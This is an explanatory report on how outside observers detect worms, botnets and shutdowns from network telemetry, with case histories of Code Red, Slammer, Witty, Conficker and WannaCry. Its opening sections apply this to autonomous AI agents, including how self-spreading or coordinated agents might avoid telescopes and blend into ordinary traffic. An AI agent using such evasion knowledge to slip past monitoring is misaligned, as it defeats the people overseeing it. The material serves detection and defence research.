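# How internet measurement detects shutdowns, worms, botnets and autonomous AI agents

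## How the internet can be watched from outside

Internet measurement is the study of what networks, and the machines on them, are doing, often by people who run neither. This is possible because almost anything a computer does on a network leaves a record on someone else's equipment. A program looking for machines to attack sends data to strangers' computers, a machine under remote control has to contact its controller, and a country that cuts itself off disappears from other countries' routing tables. Such records are called telemetry, which means the traffic summaries, logs and alerts that networks and machines produce about their own activity. A vantage point is a place on the network from which someone can observe some of that activity.

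Since the worms of 2001 (a worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help), researchers have used telemetry to track outbreaks, count hijacked machines and date government shutdowns. By 2026, AI agents had raised the same problem of detection. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. If an agent spread by itself, or if someone used one in an attack and kept quiet about it, outsiders would have to find it in similar telemetry records. Whether they could depends a good deal on who holds which records, and a single web request shows how unevenly these are spread.

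### One web request, step by step

When someone at home opens www.example.com in a browser, their laptop sends packets, which are small parcels of data with delivery information at the front. This information includes the IP addresses of the sender and recipient. An IP address is a 32-bit number in IPv4, the older version of the protocol, and a 128-bit number in IPv6, according to course notes from MIT. The packet also carries a port number, which identifies the program it is meant for (443 for encrypted web pages, 23 for an old remote-login service called Telnet). Encryption can hide a packet's contents but not its destination from the networks that have to deliver it, and much outside observation depends on this.

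To find the address that matches a name, the laptop uses the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. *DNS Privacy Considerations* (Wicinski, 2021) describes the steps. The laptop sends its query to a recursive resolver, a server usually run by the internet provider or by a public service such as Google's. If the resolver has no stored answer, it queries a root server, which refers it to the servers for .com, which refer it to the servers for example.com, which return the address. The resolver then stores the answer for a while. Its operator can log nearly every query, along with the address of the customer who sent it. Because stored answers settle many queries, only the remainder reach the operator of the example.com servers, and those normally come from the resolver's address.

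Some observers also collect the answers from real lookups into a history of which names pointed to which addresses, called passive DNS. Wicinski notes that the well-known services discard the address of the person asking, so an investigator can learn from them that somebody looked up a suspicious name, but not who. Encrypted DNS prevents an eavesdropper between the laptop and the resolver from reading lookups, but the resolver's operator can still see them.

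The laptop can now send its first packet towards the site, across several independently run networks called autonomous systems. Each is run by an organisation such as an internet provider, university or cloud company, and has its own identifying number. *BGP in 2025* (2026), from APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, counts about 77,900 of them in January 2026. They find paths to one another through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to announce the addresses they can reach. A router that receives an announcement compares it with the routes it already holds. If the new route is better, the router adopts it and announces it to its neighbours. When a block of addresses becomes unreachable, a withdrawal spreads the same way, and each router either switches to another path or passes the withdrawal on. The global routing table held about 1.05 million IPv4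 routes at the start of 2026.

Anyone can study these announcements. RouteViews, a project at the University of Oregon, has collected them since 1997 and saves full tables every two hours. RIPE NCC, the registry for Europe and the Middle East, runs 27 collectors of its own. When fire broke out in a Cairo telecommunications hub on 7 July 2025, these archives showed an anomaly in the routes of four Egyptian networks the same day. No single collector has the true table. APNIC finds differences of around 50,000 routes between the networks that feed the archives, because the routes a network receives depend on its position in the internet. The archives also record only claims about reachability, not whether anybody sent a packet. That information has to come from the networks on the path, each of which can record the packets it carries.

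Those networks can read less than they used to. In 2015 some 30 to 45% of traffic in the Chrome browser was encrypted, and by 2020 the figure was 95 to 99%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chrome to Make HTTPS Mandatory by Default in 2026*. Encryption prevents an observer on the path from seeing which page a visitor opens or what it contains, but the site's name has traditionally remained visible. One server may host thousands of sites, so the browser's opening message has to name the one it wants. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, calls this name perhaps the most sensitive information that TLS 1.3, the current encryption protocol, leaves unencrypted. Under the remedy it describes, a standard since March 2026, the browser encrypts the real opening message with a key that the hosting company publishes, then places it inside another opening message that bears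 the company's own name. An eavesdropper can tell which company the browser is connecting to, but not which of the company's sites.

In *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues scanned 13.4 million domains and found Encrypted Client Hello, which hides a site's name from networks along the path, on 8.2% of them in February 2025. Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for millions of websites, accounted for 99.99% of those. On 5,207 of 150,778 domains tested in a real browser, the main site hid its name but a subdomain such as "www" or "cdn" revealed it. The 8.2% figure may well be out of date, but the concentration matters more for outside observation, because one company can still read site names that are hidden from every network along the path. According to guidance from the IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards, QUIC also limits what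 outside networks can see, because this newer transport protocol encrypts much of the connection signalling that its predecessor TCP leaves open. Network operators can still see addresses and the timing and volume of traffic.

The server at the far end decrypts the request and answers it. It can log the time, the visitor's IP address (often that of a home router shared by a whole family), the page requested and whatever the browser reports about itself. This is the fullest record of the trip. The site's owner has access to it, and so does any company, such as Cloudflare, that decrypts the traffic on the owner's behalf.

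### The instruments

A network telescope is a block of routed but unused internet addresses whose incoming traffic is recorded. Nobody has a normal reason to send anything there, so what arrives is a mistake, a probe or a side effect of an attack elsewhere. As Merit Network's *ORION Network Telescope* explains, an attacker who floods a website often forges random sender addresses, the victim replies to those addresses, and some of the replies reach the telescope. Universities and research networks run the large telescopes. Merit, in Michigan, has about 500,000 unused addresses. The largest telescope that researchers can use is run by CAIDA, a research centre in San Diego, on address space that belongs to an amateur-radio organisation. According to CAIDA's *The UCSD Network Telescope*, vetted academics get free access and vetted companies can buy a licence, but sensitive live data stays on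 CAIDA's own machines. Since a telescope never replies, its records show that a machine tried to connect and on which port, but seldom what it would have done after getting in. A telescope also misses attackers who connect only to carefully chosen targets.

Telescope coverage is also shrinking. Kempen, Mok and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation*, report that CAIDA's telescope is down to 63.56% of its original size as owners reclaim and sell scarce IPv4 addresses, and that scanners can easily avoid its well-known range. They ran it for over two weeks in April 2025 alongside a little-known Dutch telescope and 336 silent machines in five commercial clouds. Only 0.60% of the 941,000 scanning sources appeared in all three datasets. Some of this low overlap is expected because 336 addresses can't catch much, but they still caught 6,800 scanners that neither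 of the far larger telescopes identified. Telescope records also have gaps. Ismail, Hammad and colleagues (2025), in *Merit Network Telescope*, found 28,549 hourly files missing from nearly twenty years of Merit's data, roughly one hour in six.

A honeypot is a decoy machine that defenders set up to record what attackers do. Unlike a telescope, it replies to incoming traffic, so it can capture the passwords an intruder tries, the commands that follow and the malicious program itself. Security companies, universities and hobbyists all run honeypots. A honeypot records only those who connect to it, and a careful attacker may recognise it and leave. Kempen and colleagues add that replying can change how scanners behave, which makes honeypot counts hard to compare with telescope counts. Most visitors are routine scanners, so false alarms are a persistent problem.

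Sinkholes detect machines that an attacker already controls. A botnet is a set of compromised machines directed by one operator, who sends them orders and collects results through a channel called command and control. The machines often find their controller by looking up a domain name. If defenders register that name first, or take it over through a court or a registry, they can point it at their own server, called a sinkhole, and the infected machines will connect there instead. The sinkhole records the address each connection came from and the time it was made. It doesn't show what the machines did earlier, and it misses any machine that is switched off or uses another channel. Many machines can also share one address, so the number of addresses is a poor estimate of the number of infected machines. Security firms, police forces and non-profit groups run sinkholes.

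In an internet-wide scan, the observer sends probes rather than receiving them. IPv4 has about 4.3 billion addresses, so at 100,000 probes a second, one pass over a single port takes about twelve hours. The companies Censys and Shodan, the non-profit Shadowserver and several universities scan constantly and catalogue which machines answer and with what software. The catalogue omits machines behind a home router or company firewall, as well as most of IPv6, which has far too many addresses to try one by one. A scan also records a machine's condition at only one moment. It can find a server with an unusual program listening on it without showing what the program is doing.

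A traffic-flow record summarizes an exchange between two machines, listing their addresses and ports, the time, and the number of packets and bytes. It leaves out the contents, so encryption makes little difference to it. Internet providers, exchange points, cloud companies and intelligence agencies are the organizations that can collect such records, and many keep only a sample because the volume is so large. Flow records from working networks could show much that telescopes miss, including which machines communicate with each other in an attack. Kempen and colleagues observe that outsiders rarely get these records, partly for privacy reasons.

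Anyone can read public logs such as the BGP archives and certificate transparency logs. Certificate transparency logs are append-only records of the certificates that vouch for websites' identities, and their operators are mostly browser makers and certificate issuers. Public logs hold only what somebody had to announce to get something done, such as making an address reachable or a website trusted. Software that works through existing sites and addresses leaves no entry in them.

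Server logs are detailed but private. Each covers one service, and its owner decides how long to keep it and who can see it. A log can't identify the person or program behind an address, and an intruder with enough control of the server may alter it. AI companies also keep logs. An agent that runs on a company's hosted model sends that company a request for every step it takes, so the company can in principle follow all of the agent's work. If an operator runs an agent on their own hardware with a freely downloaded model, no AI company has such a log.

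### What counts as anomalous autonomous activity

Anomalous autonomous activity is behaviour by software that no person directs step by step and that is unusual for the place where it is observed. A search engine's crawler doesn't qualify because website operators expect it, and neither does an intruder who types each command by hand, because that activity isn't autonomous. The place matters because the same packet can be ordinary at a web server and strange at an address that no machine has ever used. Network telescopes monitor such unused addresses, so almost everything that reaches them is out of place, and nobody has to work out first what normal traffic looks like. Much of this traffic still comes from companies like Censys that scan the internet every day. On a busy website, somebody has to know the usual traffic well to recognise the unusual.

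Three quite different things can fit the definition, and they leave their traces in different places.

A self-spreading program must contact new machines. If it picks addresses at random, some of its probes will land in network telescopes and honeypots, and the number of probes grows as it infects more machines. Such programs are the easiest for outsiders to detect. Detection is harder if the program chooses its victims from a list, or spreads through email or stolen passwords.

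A coordinated group of agents doesn't need to probe other computers. Its members can open accounts, edit pages and send messages through ordinary websites over encrypted connections, so their individual packets may look normal. Similarities across accounts, such as the same phrasing, active hours and unusual tasks, reveal the group. The people in a position to notice them run the sites or the models, or read the pages that the agents change.

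A concealed attack is hard to detect from outside because the attacker picks a target, contacts few other machines and tries to blend in. The best evidence is in the victim's logs, and perhaps in the records of companies whose servers or models the attacker used. The victim and these companies may prefer not to disclose it, as may a government that ran the operation or discovered it by means it wants to protect. An outsider then needs a record that none of them controls.

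Cases as different as these can be compared by asking what trace the activity left, who held it, how long it took anyone to recognise it, and what people then did. The second and third questions are separate because someone can hold a record of an event without knowing that it happened. The Mirai botnet of hijacked cameras and home routers is an example. *Discovering Mirai-infected IoT devices via Merit's network telescope* (2017) dates the first Mirai probe in Merit Network's telescope to 1 August 2016. Merit's researchers could identify such probes only by a quirk in the botnet's source code, which its author posted on a hacker forum that September. Until then, the probes were stored unrecognised among billions of other packets. Responses to the cases range from warning the owners of infected machines, to seizing a domain name, to doing nothing.

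## Code Red, Slammer and Witty: worms seen in unused address space

Code Red, Slammer and Witty, released between 2001 and 2004, picked their targets at random, so researchers with network telescopes could count the infected machines and measure how fast the worms spread. For Witty, they also identified the machine that probably started the outbreak.

Code Red attacked Microsoft's web-server software in July 2001, a little over two weeks after the company released a fix. The security firm eEye recognised the worm within about a day from logs of the attacks. In the first version, every copy started its random-number generator from the same values, so all copies tried the same addresses in the same order and the worm spread slowly. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown, describes the worm's traces in CAIDA's telescope, which then covered one in 256 of all IPv4 addresses. Infected machines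 kept probing the same 23 addresses in the telescope, and the researchers got the same 23 when they ran the generator from the worm's code. The first three machines to probe them were not on any of the worm's target lists, which suggests that the attacker had broken into those three separately to start the outbreak.

A corrected version followed at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. It infected more than 359,000 addresses in under 14 hours, at up to 2,000 a minute, and stopped spreading at midnight because its author had programmed it to. Probe counts analysed in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) suggest that by then it had found most of the machines it was going to find. At 16:30, close to the peak, a filter on a campus router blocked outside traffic from reaching the telescope, and the researchers filled the gap with sampled flow records from the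 router.

Counting addresses also overstated the size of the outbreak. In two weeks of August, Moore and his co-authors recorded two million infected addresses, but only 143,000 were active in the busiest ten minutes. The gap arose largely because providers often give a computer a new address each time it connects. The researchers also probed 10,000 of the computers infected in July every day to see whether they had been patched. Despite heavy news coverage, only 32% had been patched before the worm resumed spreading on 1 August. The share then rose to 64%.

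Slammer began spreading on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, against about 37 minutes for Code Red, and that over 90% of vulnerable machines were infected within ten minutes. Slammer was faster because it fitted into a single 404-byte packet that needed no answer, whereas Code Red had to wait for each target to answer before sending the attack. A machine infected with Slammer could therefore send copies as fast as its connection allowed, in one case 26,000 a second. The flood of packets led to cancelled flights and cash-machine failures. Within an hour many networks were blocking the port Slammer used, which relieved the congestion but came too late to prevent most infections.

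The telescopes recorded at least 75,000 infected machines. The true number is higher, because two programming mistakes in Slammer's random-number generator confined each copy to part of the address space, and many copies never probed a monitored address. The researchers could still estimate the total scanning rate, since the copies started at different points and together covered the whole address space. They also warned that if Slammer had stopped after ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days.

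### Reconstructing Witty from its random numbers

Witty attacked firewall products from Internet Security Systems in March 2004, one day after the company announced the flaw. In *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, Shannon and Moore (2004) estimate that it infected at most 12,000 machines, nearly all that were vulnerable, and peaked after about 45 minutes. They give no doubling time, but growing from 160 infected machines at 30 seconds to 12,000 takes just over six doublings, so the number must have doubled in less than about seven minutes early on. Witty also overwrote random parts of the disk, and half the infected machines had become inactive within twelve hours.

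The telescope recorded 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds of Witty's spread, far more than one copy could have found by random probing. Shannon and Moore concluded that the attacker began with a prepared list of targets or with machines they already controlled.

Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005) learned much more from the same recordings in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*. Computers usually produce "random" numbers by calculation. Witty's generator multiplied its last number by 214,013, added 2,531,011 and kept the remainder after division by 2³². Anyone who knows one of these 32-bit numbers in full can therefore calculate every number before and after it.

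Each Witty packet contained the top halves of three consecutive numbers from the worm's random number generator. The first two formed the destination address, and the third was the destination port. The bottom half of the first number was missing, but it could take only 65,536 values. Kumar and his co-authors tried each value, calculated the two numbers that would follow, and compared their top halves with the packet. In their experiments exactly one value always fitted, so one packet at the telescope was enough to recover the state of the generator on the machine that sent it.

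This let them check the telescope itself. They could calculate how many packets a machine had sent between two that arrived, and so how many had gone missing. At the height of the outbreak, the telescope was losing nearly 30% of the packets it should have received because its internet connection was full. They also found that Witty could never probe 10% of all addresses because of the way it joined half-numbers. The worm restarted its generator from the number of milliseconds since the machine was switched on, so they could work out when individual victims had last rebooted.

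One source didn't fit the generator's sequence at all. It appeared near the very start and sent valid Witty packets, all the same size, only to addresses whose second half repeated the first, such as 18.7.18.7. Kumar and colleagues concluded that this was "Patient Zero", a machine running a separate program that the attacker had used to release the worm. Its address belonged to a European internet provider, and they passed it to law enforcement. The address may not lead to the attacker, who could have controlled the machine from somewhere else through a chain of other hijacked computers.

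They were also fairly sure about the target list. Of the 135 infected machines at one US military site, 110 appeared within ten seconds, and all 135 had rebooted 29 days earlier, perhaps to install the vulnerable software. They speculated that the attacker was an insider at Internet Security Systems who knew about the installation. The security blog Errata Security (2014) disagreed. Some of the firewall products could be infected just by inspecting traffic addressed to other machines, and Errata Security estimated that military systems were monitoring around 10% of all IPv4 addresses. On that estimate, one of the worm's first random packets would have infected a military machine by chance, and the worm would then have spread quickly over fast military links.

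Kumar and colleagues had considered a version of this explanation but rejected it because many of the machines started scanning before any Witty packet had reached even their local block of 65,536 addresses. That is good evidence that the machines weren't monitoring only their own block, but they could have been monitoring much larger ranges, as Errata Security proposed. The target list is therefore likely but not proved.

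### How long a telescope has to wait

Suppose a telescope covers a fraction f of all addresses and an infected machine sends probes to addresses picked at random. Each probe misses the telescope with probability 1 − f. The probes are independent, so all n of them miss with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, and the chance that the telescope receives at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a telescope covers a fraction f of the address space, a machine probing at random first hits it after 1/f probes on average. A telescope with 4.7 million addresses covers about 0.0011 of the IPv4 space, so the average is about 914 probes. That takes 9 seconds if the machine sends 100 probes a second, 15 minutes at one a second, and 38 days at one an hour. The chance of a hit within that time is only about 63%, and a 95% chance takes three times as long.

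*Network Telescopes* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2004) uses the same formula to show how a telescope's size affects detection. A machine that sends ten probes a second, about Code Red's rate, takes an average of 26 seconds to hit a telescope the size of CAIDA's original one. The average is 1.8 hours for a telescope with 65,536 addresses and 19 days for one with 256. If the machine sends only ten probes, even the largest of these telescopes has less than a 4% chance of receiving one.

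The wait is much shorter for a whole outbreak than for one machine, because n counts the probes from every copy. Ten thousand machines that each send one probe an hour would first reach the 4.7-million-address telescope in under six minutes on average. That probe might go unrecognised, because even before Code Red, between 100 and 600 machines were probing CAIDA's telescope in any two-hour period.

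Today's telescopes are smaller. CAIDA's has shrunk from one address in 256 to about one in 400, based on a figure from Kempen and colleagues. Merit Network's is about a tenth of the size of the telescope in the example above, so it takes about ten times as long to detect a machine. It would take about a year on average to record one that sends a probe every hour.

### Estimating growth before the peak

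Staniford and colleagues modelled Code Red with the logistic equation, which epidemiologists use for a disease in a fixed population. If a is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, and K is the number of victims that each infected machine finds per hour at the start, then

da/dt = K a (1 − a)

New infections rise with a because every infected machine sends probes. They fall with 1 − a because there are fewer machines left to infect. The solution is

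a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

which is an S-shaped curve. It grows exponentially at first, passes one half at time T, and then levels off. Staniford and colleagues fitted the curve to hourly probe counts from a single organisation, Chemical Abstracts Service, and found K = 1.8 for 19 July. When the worm returned on 1 August, K was only 0.7. They inferred that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable machines. The direct survey had found 32% shortly before, so a growth rate measured at one site seems to be a rough guide to patching.

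The published doubling times, 8.5 seconds for Slammer and 37 minutes for Code Red, may be too long. In the model, the number of infected machines doubles every (ln 2)/K early in an outbreak. With the rates that the researchers fitted (7 a minute for Slammer and 1.6 an hour for Code Red), that gives about 6 seconds and 26 minutes. The published times are close to 1/K, which is the time one machine needs to find one victim without help from new victims. Either way, Slammer's infections doubled more than 200 times as fast as Code Red's.

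For an early warning, someone has to estimate the growth rate while a is still tiny. Zou, Gao and colleagues (2003), in *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms*, designed a system to do this. Many networks would report probes to their unused addresses to a warning centre. If the total stayed above an alarm threshold for, say, three minutes in a row, the centre would start a Kalman filter, a standard procedure for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. In one-minute steps, the epidemic model becomes

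y(t) = (1 + α) y(t − 1) − c y(t − 1)² + noise

Here y(t) is the number of probes recorded in minute t, α is the growth rate per minute, and c accounts for the shrinking number of machines left to infect. Every minute the filter predicts the new count from the previous one, using its current estimates of α and c. It then corrects those estimates based on the difference between the predicted and actual counts. During a worm outbreak, α should settle around a positive constant. During an ordinary burst of scanning, it should settle around zero or not at all. A simple threshold doesn't distinguish between the two, so it produces many false alarms.

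Zou and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Code Red outbreak with 360,000 vulnerable machines and about a million monitored addresses. The filter started at minute 128. Its estimate was still rough but had stabilised by the time the worm had infected 1 to 2% of the machines, between minutes 199 and 223. Under the logistic equation, infections grow fastest when half the machines are infected, which would be about two hours later. In a simulated Slammer outbreak, the filter also succeeded when about 1% of the machines were infected, after 45 seconds, but half would have been infected about 50 seconds later. Only automatic blocking could respond in that time. The simulations were also fairly easy for the filter, because the background noise for both worms came from one network's simple record of Code Red traffic.

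### Worms that avoid unused addresses

Code Red II, an unrelated worm that appeared in August 2001, was harder to track because it sent only one probe in eight to a random address and the rest to addresses close to the infected machine's own. CAIDA's telescope recorded no change in the overall number of probes when the worm broke out.

A worm with a list of targets doesn't need random probes. Staniford and colleagues calculated that if an attacker first listed nearly all the vulnerable servers, and the worm's copies divided the list among themselves, the worm could infect almost all of those servers in under thirty seconds. A telescope would receive no probes, because the list would contain no unused addresses. Zou and colleagues' filter did detect a simulated worm with a list of 1,000 machines at the usual 1 to 2%, but that worm switched to random probing after it finished the list.

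Staniford and colleagues worried even more about what they called contagion worms, which spread only through connections that people make anyway. An infected website could pass the worm to a visitor's browser, which would pass it to the next vulnerable site the visitor opened. File-sharing programs were an especially good route because every user ran similar software and exchanged large files with strangers. In November 2001, 5,800 computers at one university exchanged data with 9 million outside addresses through such programs. A worm that followed these connections could have reached most of those addresses within a month while causing almost no unusual traffic. A worm that chose its targets by reasoning about them could avoid telescopes in a similar way.

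IPv6 has too many addresses for a worm to find victims by scanning at random, as Zou and colleagues pointed out. At Slammer's peak rate of 55 million probes a second across all infected machines, it would take more than 10,000 years to try every address in one standard IPv6 subnet, which a single home or office network might use. Any worm that did spread over IPv6 would have to find its victims some other way, and a telescope would probably miss it.

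### A disease-control centre for the internet

In 2002, people identified worms through informal emails on a few mailing lists, which took hours at best. Staniford and colleagues proposed a "Cyber-Center for Disease Control", modelled on the US public-health agency. It would detect outbreaks, analyse the worm's code and help stop the infection. Between outbreaks, it would watch for newly popular software that a worm could exploit, prepare detectors for it, and promote software designs that are harder to attack.

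The plan needed sensors across the internet, probably in the large networks that carry everyone's traffic, and varied or secret enough that an attacker couldn't design a worm to avoid them. It also needed agents that could block a worm's traffic automatically. Staniford and colleagues said they didn't know who should control these agents, or who would be liable if one blocked something legitimate. They were also torn about how open the centre should be. Publishing its findings during an outbreak could let outside experts help, but the attacker could read them too, and some companies would refuse to hand over data that might become public. They expected the centre to end up partly open, which would require slow manual checks on the information going in and out. At the least, they wanted national centres to keep close links, because a worm released during the American night would get faster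 attention in Europe or Asia.

Some organisations already performed parts of the first role. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, opened its Internet Storm Center in November 2000, and by 2003 the centre was collecting more than 3 million log entries a day from participants' intrusion detectors. CERT and CAIDA were also monitoring. But Zou and colleagues wrote in 2003 that there was no national centre for monitoring and defence. No institution had the authority to install sensors or blocking agents across the internet, and during Slammer individual networks set up their own filters.

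The telescopes lasted, mainly as research instruments. Merit Network, with support from the US National Science Foundation, stores incoming packets in hourly files. Its software groups the packets in each file into events such as scans and uploads the results to a database researchers can search. This works well for studying an outbreak afterwards, but a worm as fast as Slammer could infect nearly every vulnerable machine before the software processed the file containing its first probes.

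## Conficker and Shadowserver: from a sinkhole to a warning someone acts on

Conficker, a worm that started infecting Windows computers in November 2008, was easy to detect from outside. For most of 20 November, about 3,000 infected computers an hour probed a network telescope at the research institute SRI International, only slightly more than the usual background. By nine the next morning, the number had reached 115,000 an hour, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security. Defenders found it harder to stop the worm's author from using the machines, and hardest to get the owners to clean them.

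### How Conficker looked for its controller

Conficker didn't rely on a few fixed domain names that defenders could seize. It calculated a new list of names every day, using what researchers call a domain-generation algorithm. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009), in *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, took the worm's code apart and found that the first version worked like this:

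1. The worm got the day's date from a large website such as Google or Yahoo.
2. It used the date to start a random-number generator, so every copy of the worm got the same "random" numbers that day.
3. With those numbers it picked between 5 and 11 letters and one of five endings, such as .com or .org. It repeated this until it had 250 names.
4. It looked up each name. If a name led to a working server, the worm asked that server for a program.
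5. It ran the program only if the worm's author had digitally signed it.

Conficker's author could do the same calculation in advance, register one name and wait for the infected machines to make contact. To prevent this, defenders had to hold all 250 names. But they could also calculate the lists months ahead, because the lists depended only on the date.

Once defenders owned a domain name, they could point it at a sinkhole and record which machines connected. But the worm's digital signature check would reject any program they sent, including one to remove the worm.

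A second version appeared on 29 December and generated its own 250 domain names a day, using eight possible endings. The security company Support Intelligence was soon registering 500 names a day at its own expense. That would have cost thousands of dollars daily for as long as the worm survived, according to CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009). On 28 January 2009 the company asked for help from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system (Piscitello, *Conficker Summary and Review*, 2010).

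ICANN agreed to waive its fees, which nobody had asked it to do before. The registries for .com, .net, .org, .info, .biz and China's .cn, which keep the master lists of names under those endings, agreed to block Conficker's domain names. The alliance, which became known as the Conficker Working Group, went public on 12 February. By then it had registered every Conficker name for the next ten days. Researchers had noticed the worm within a day, but it took almost twelve weeks from the start of the outbreak to close off the names.

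### Fifty thousand names a day

Four days later, the author released another version that could accept programs sent straight to an infected machine, without using a domain name. A bigger rewrite, usually called Conficker C, followed within weeks. From 1 April it would generate 50,000 domain names a day under more than 100 endings, mostly country codes, and each machine would try 500 of them. Infected machines could also pass programs directly to one another.

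The Working Group had less than three weeks to recruit registries worldwide. Country registries generally have no formal relationship with ICANN and may have to follow local law, as SecurityWeek notes. Some wouldn't block a name without a court order, and Piscitello points out that even a day's delay can defeat the effort when the list changes daily. ICANN's contact details for some registries were wrong, and one registry accused it of making threats. Most registries cooperated anyway. According to The Rendon Group, the alliance blocked all the new names on 1 April, and the worm's behaviour didn't change that day.

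Blocking could also hurt bystanders, because the algorithm sometimes produced names that somebody already owned. One belonged to Southwest Airlines, whose website could have slowed down or crashed on 13 March when millions of infected machines tried to reach it. The airline pointed the name at one of the group's sinkholes.

The longer list made each missed name less dangerous. Under the older versions, every machine tried every name, so a single missed name could let the author reach the whole botnet. The group failed to register two names in March, and the author used them to upgrade machines to Conficker C. If each Conficker C machine chose its 500 names at random, only 1% of the machines would try any given name in a day. The author would have needed about 69 names to reach half of them, since 1 − 0.99⁶⁹ is roughly 0.5.

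Some members of the Working Group suspected that the 50,000 domain names were a distraction and that the direct connections between machines were the real threat. A week after 1 April, the worm's author used those connections to install fake antivirus software. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people paid for it. Police arrested several people linked to the scheme in 2011. The Working Group had kept control of most of the older botnet, but its method depended on the goodwill of a hundred organisations, and the worm's author could make the task much larger by changing a few lines of code.

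### Why addresses are not machines

By March 2009, SRI had counted 4.7 million addresses infected with the first version of Conficker, but Porras and colleagues estimated that fewer than a million machines were active. For the second version, they counted 6.7 million addresses and estimated fewer than 3 million machines. The gap between addresses and machines grows with time. Asghari and colleagues found 223 million different addresses in the Working Group's sinkhole records for 2009 alone.

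As with Code Red, changing addresses inflate the count, while shared addresses reduce it. Suppose there are 30 infected computers that all contact a sinkhole every day:

| Where the computers are | Computers | Addresses in one day | Addresses in seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten homes whose provider changes addresses daily | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| Ten homes whose addresses stay the same | 10 | 10 | 10 |
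| One office with a shared address | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 21 | 81 |

The daily count is too low and the weekly count far too high. The weekly count also makes the first group look seven times as badly infected as the second. This distorts comparisons between countries, because German providers typically changed a customer's address every 24 hours, while Dutch customers could keep theirs for months.

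Porras and colleagues dealt with this by using the number of addresses seen in three days as an upper limit. Asghari and colleagues used the average number of addresses per hour. An hourly count misses every computer that is switched off, but address changes hardly affect it, so it can show how quickly a country's infections rise or fall. It can't correct for shared addresses, so Asghari and colleagues left out India, where providers commonly put many customers behind one address.

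Each copy of Conficker also reported how many other machines it had infected, but these counts appear to overstate the worm's spread. Porras and colleagues added them up for just seven countries and got more than 27 million, most likely because the worm could infect the same machine repeatedly and count it each time.

### WannaCry: one name that stopped a worm

WannaCry was a worm that encrypted people's files and demanded payment to restore them. It began spreading at 07:44 UTC on 12 May 2017, according to Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack*. Each copy first tried to contact a long, meaningless domain name that nobody had registered. If it got an answer, it shut down. Otherwise, it encrypted the victim's files and tried to infect other machines.

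Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Kryptos Logic, registered the name that afternoon to track the infections. The worm had been spreading for just over seven hours. He didn't know that registering the name would stop the worm, which is why his account, published as MalwareTech (2017), is titled *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks*. Hutchins told TechCentral that 5,000 or 6,000 machines connected to his sinkhole immediately, and 200,000 within an hour.

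By 19 May the sinkhole had received 416,989 connections that didn't come from web browsers, according to MalwareTech's *Note on WannaCrypt Infection Count Accuracy* (2017). Hutchins excluded browsers because news coverage had led curious people to visit the domain. Nearly all the remaining connections came from copies of WannaCry that then shut down, so the total doesn't show how many machines the worm had harmed before he registered the domain. Kryptos Logic used the rate of later connections to estimate the worm's earlier spread, and told Congress that it might have affected one to two million machines in those first hours.

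The number of connections is also a poor measure of the number of machines. During one later week, the sinkhole received 17 million connections from about 630,000 addresses, according to TechSpot's *WannaCry still lies dormant on thousands of computers*. That is an average of 27 per address.

The defence was also fragile. A network administrator who blocked the domain name because it looked malicious would have allowed WannaCry to run. Attackers tried to knock the sinkhole offline, and Kryptos Logic eventually moved it to Cloudflare for protection. *WannaCry* (2017) reports that by 15 May a version of the worm had a different domain name built in, which Check Point Research registered. A version without such a check would have kept spreading.

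### The path of a warning

Darknet (2017) reported that Hutchins sent the addresses from his sinkhole to the FBI and the Shadowserver Foundation so that they could warn the victims. Shadowserver scans the internet, runs sinkholes and collects similar data from others. It had earlier set up the first mailing list for fighting Conficker.

Every day Shadowserver sends free reports to network operators and national CERTs. A CERT is a computer emergency response team, which receives and passes on security warnings for a country or organisation. Recipients must prove they are responsible for a set of addresses, and they get only the entries for those addresses. A typical entry gives the address, the time of the connection, the port it came from and the suspected infection.

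Suppose an infected laptop in Munich contacts a sinkhole on Monday evening. On Tuesday Shadowserver sends a record of the contact to Germany's national CERT, which forwards it to the laptop's internet provider. The provider has to find out which customer had the address on Monday evening, because another household may have it by now. If several customers shared the address, the provider also needs the port number and a time accurate to the second. It can then email the customer or restrict the connection until someone has cleaned the laptop. The customer has to believe the email, work out which device is infected and remove the malware.

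The warning can fail at any of these steps. The CERT may have no working contact at the provider, the provider may have deleted its records or decided that the work isn't worth the cost, and the customer may take the message for a scam. Shadowserver can see whether the laptop stops connecting, but not whether the owner cleaned it, switched it off or threw it away.

CERTs and companies also need to know whom they can trust with a warning. FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, is an international association that vets its members and helps them find their counterparts abroad. It also maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that tell a recipient how far a warning may travel:

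- RED restricts it to the individuals who received it.
- AMBER+STRICT allows it to circulate within their organisation.
- AMBER also allows the organisation to tell its clients, if they need to know.
- GREEN allows it to circulate in the wider security community.
- CLEAR allows anyone to publish it.

The labels have no legal force, but anyone who ignores them may not get the next warning. Piscitello found that the Conficker group hadn't classified or encrypted sensitive information consistently. Its main mailing list had grown to at least 300 people by late March 2009, and some members feared that the worm's author was reading it. But strict labels can make a warning useless. A CERT that receives an infected address marked RED can't pass it to the provider, which may be the only organisation able to identify the owner.

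### Do people act on warnings?

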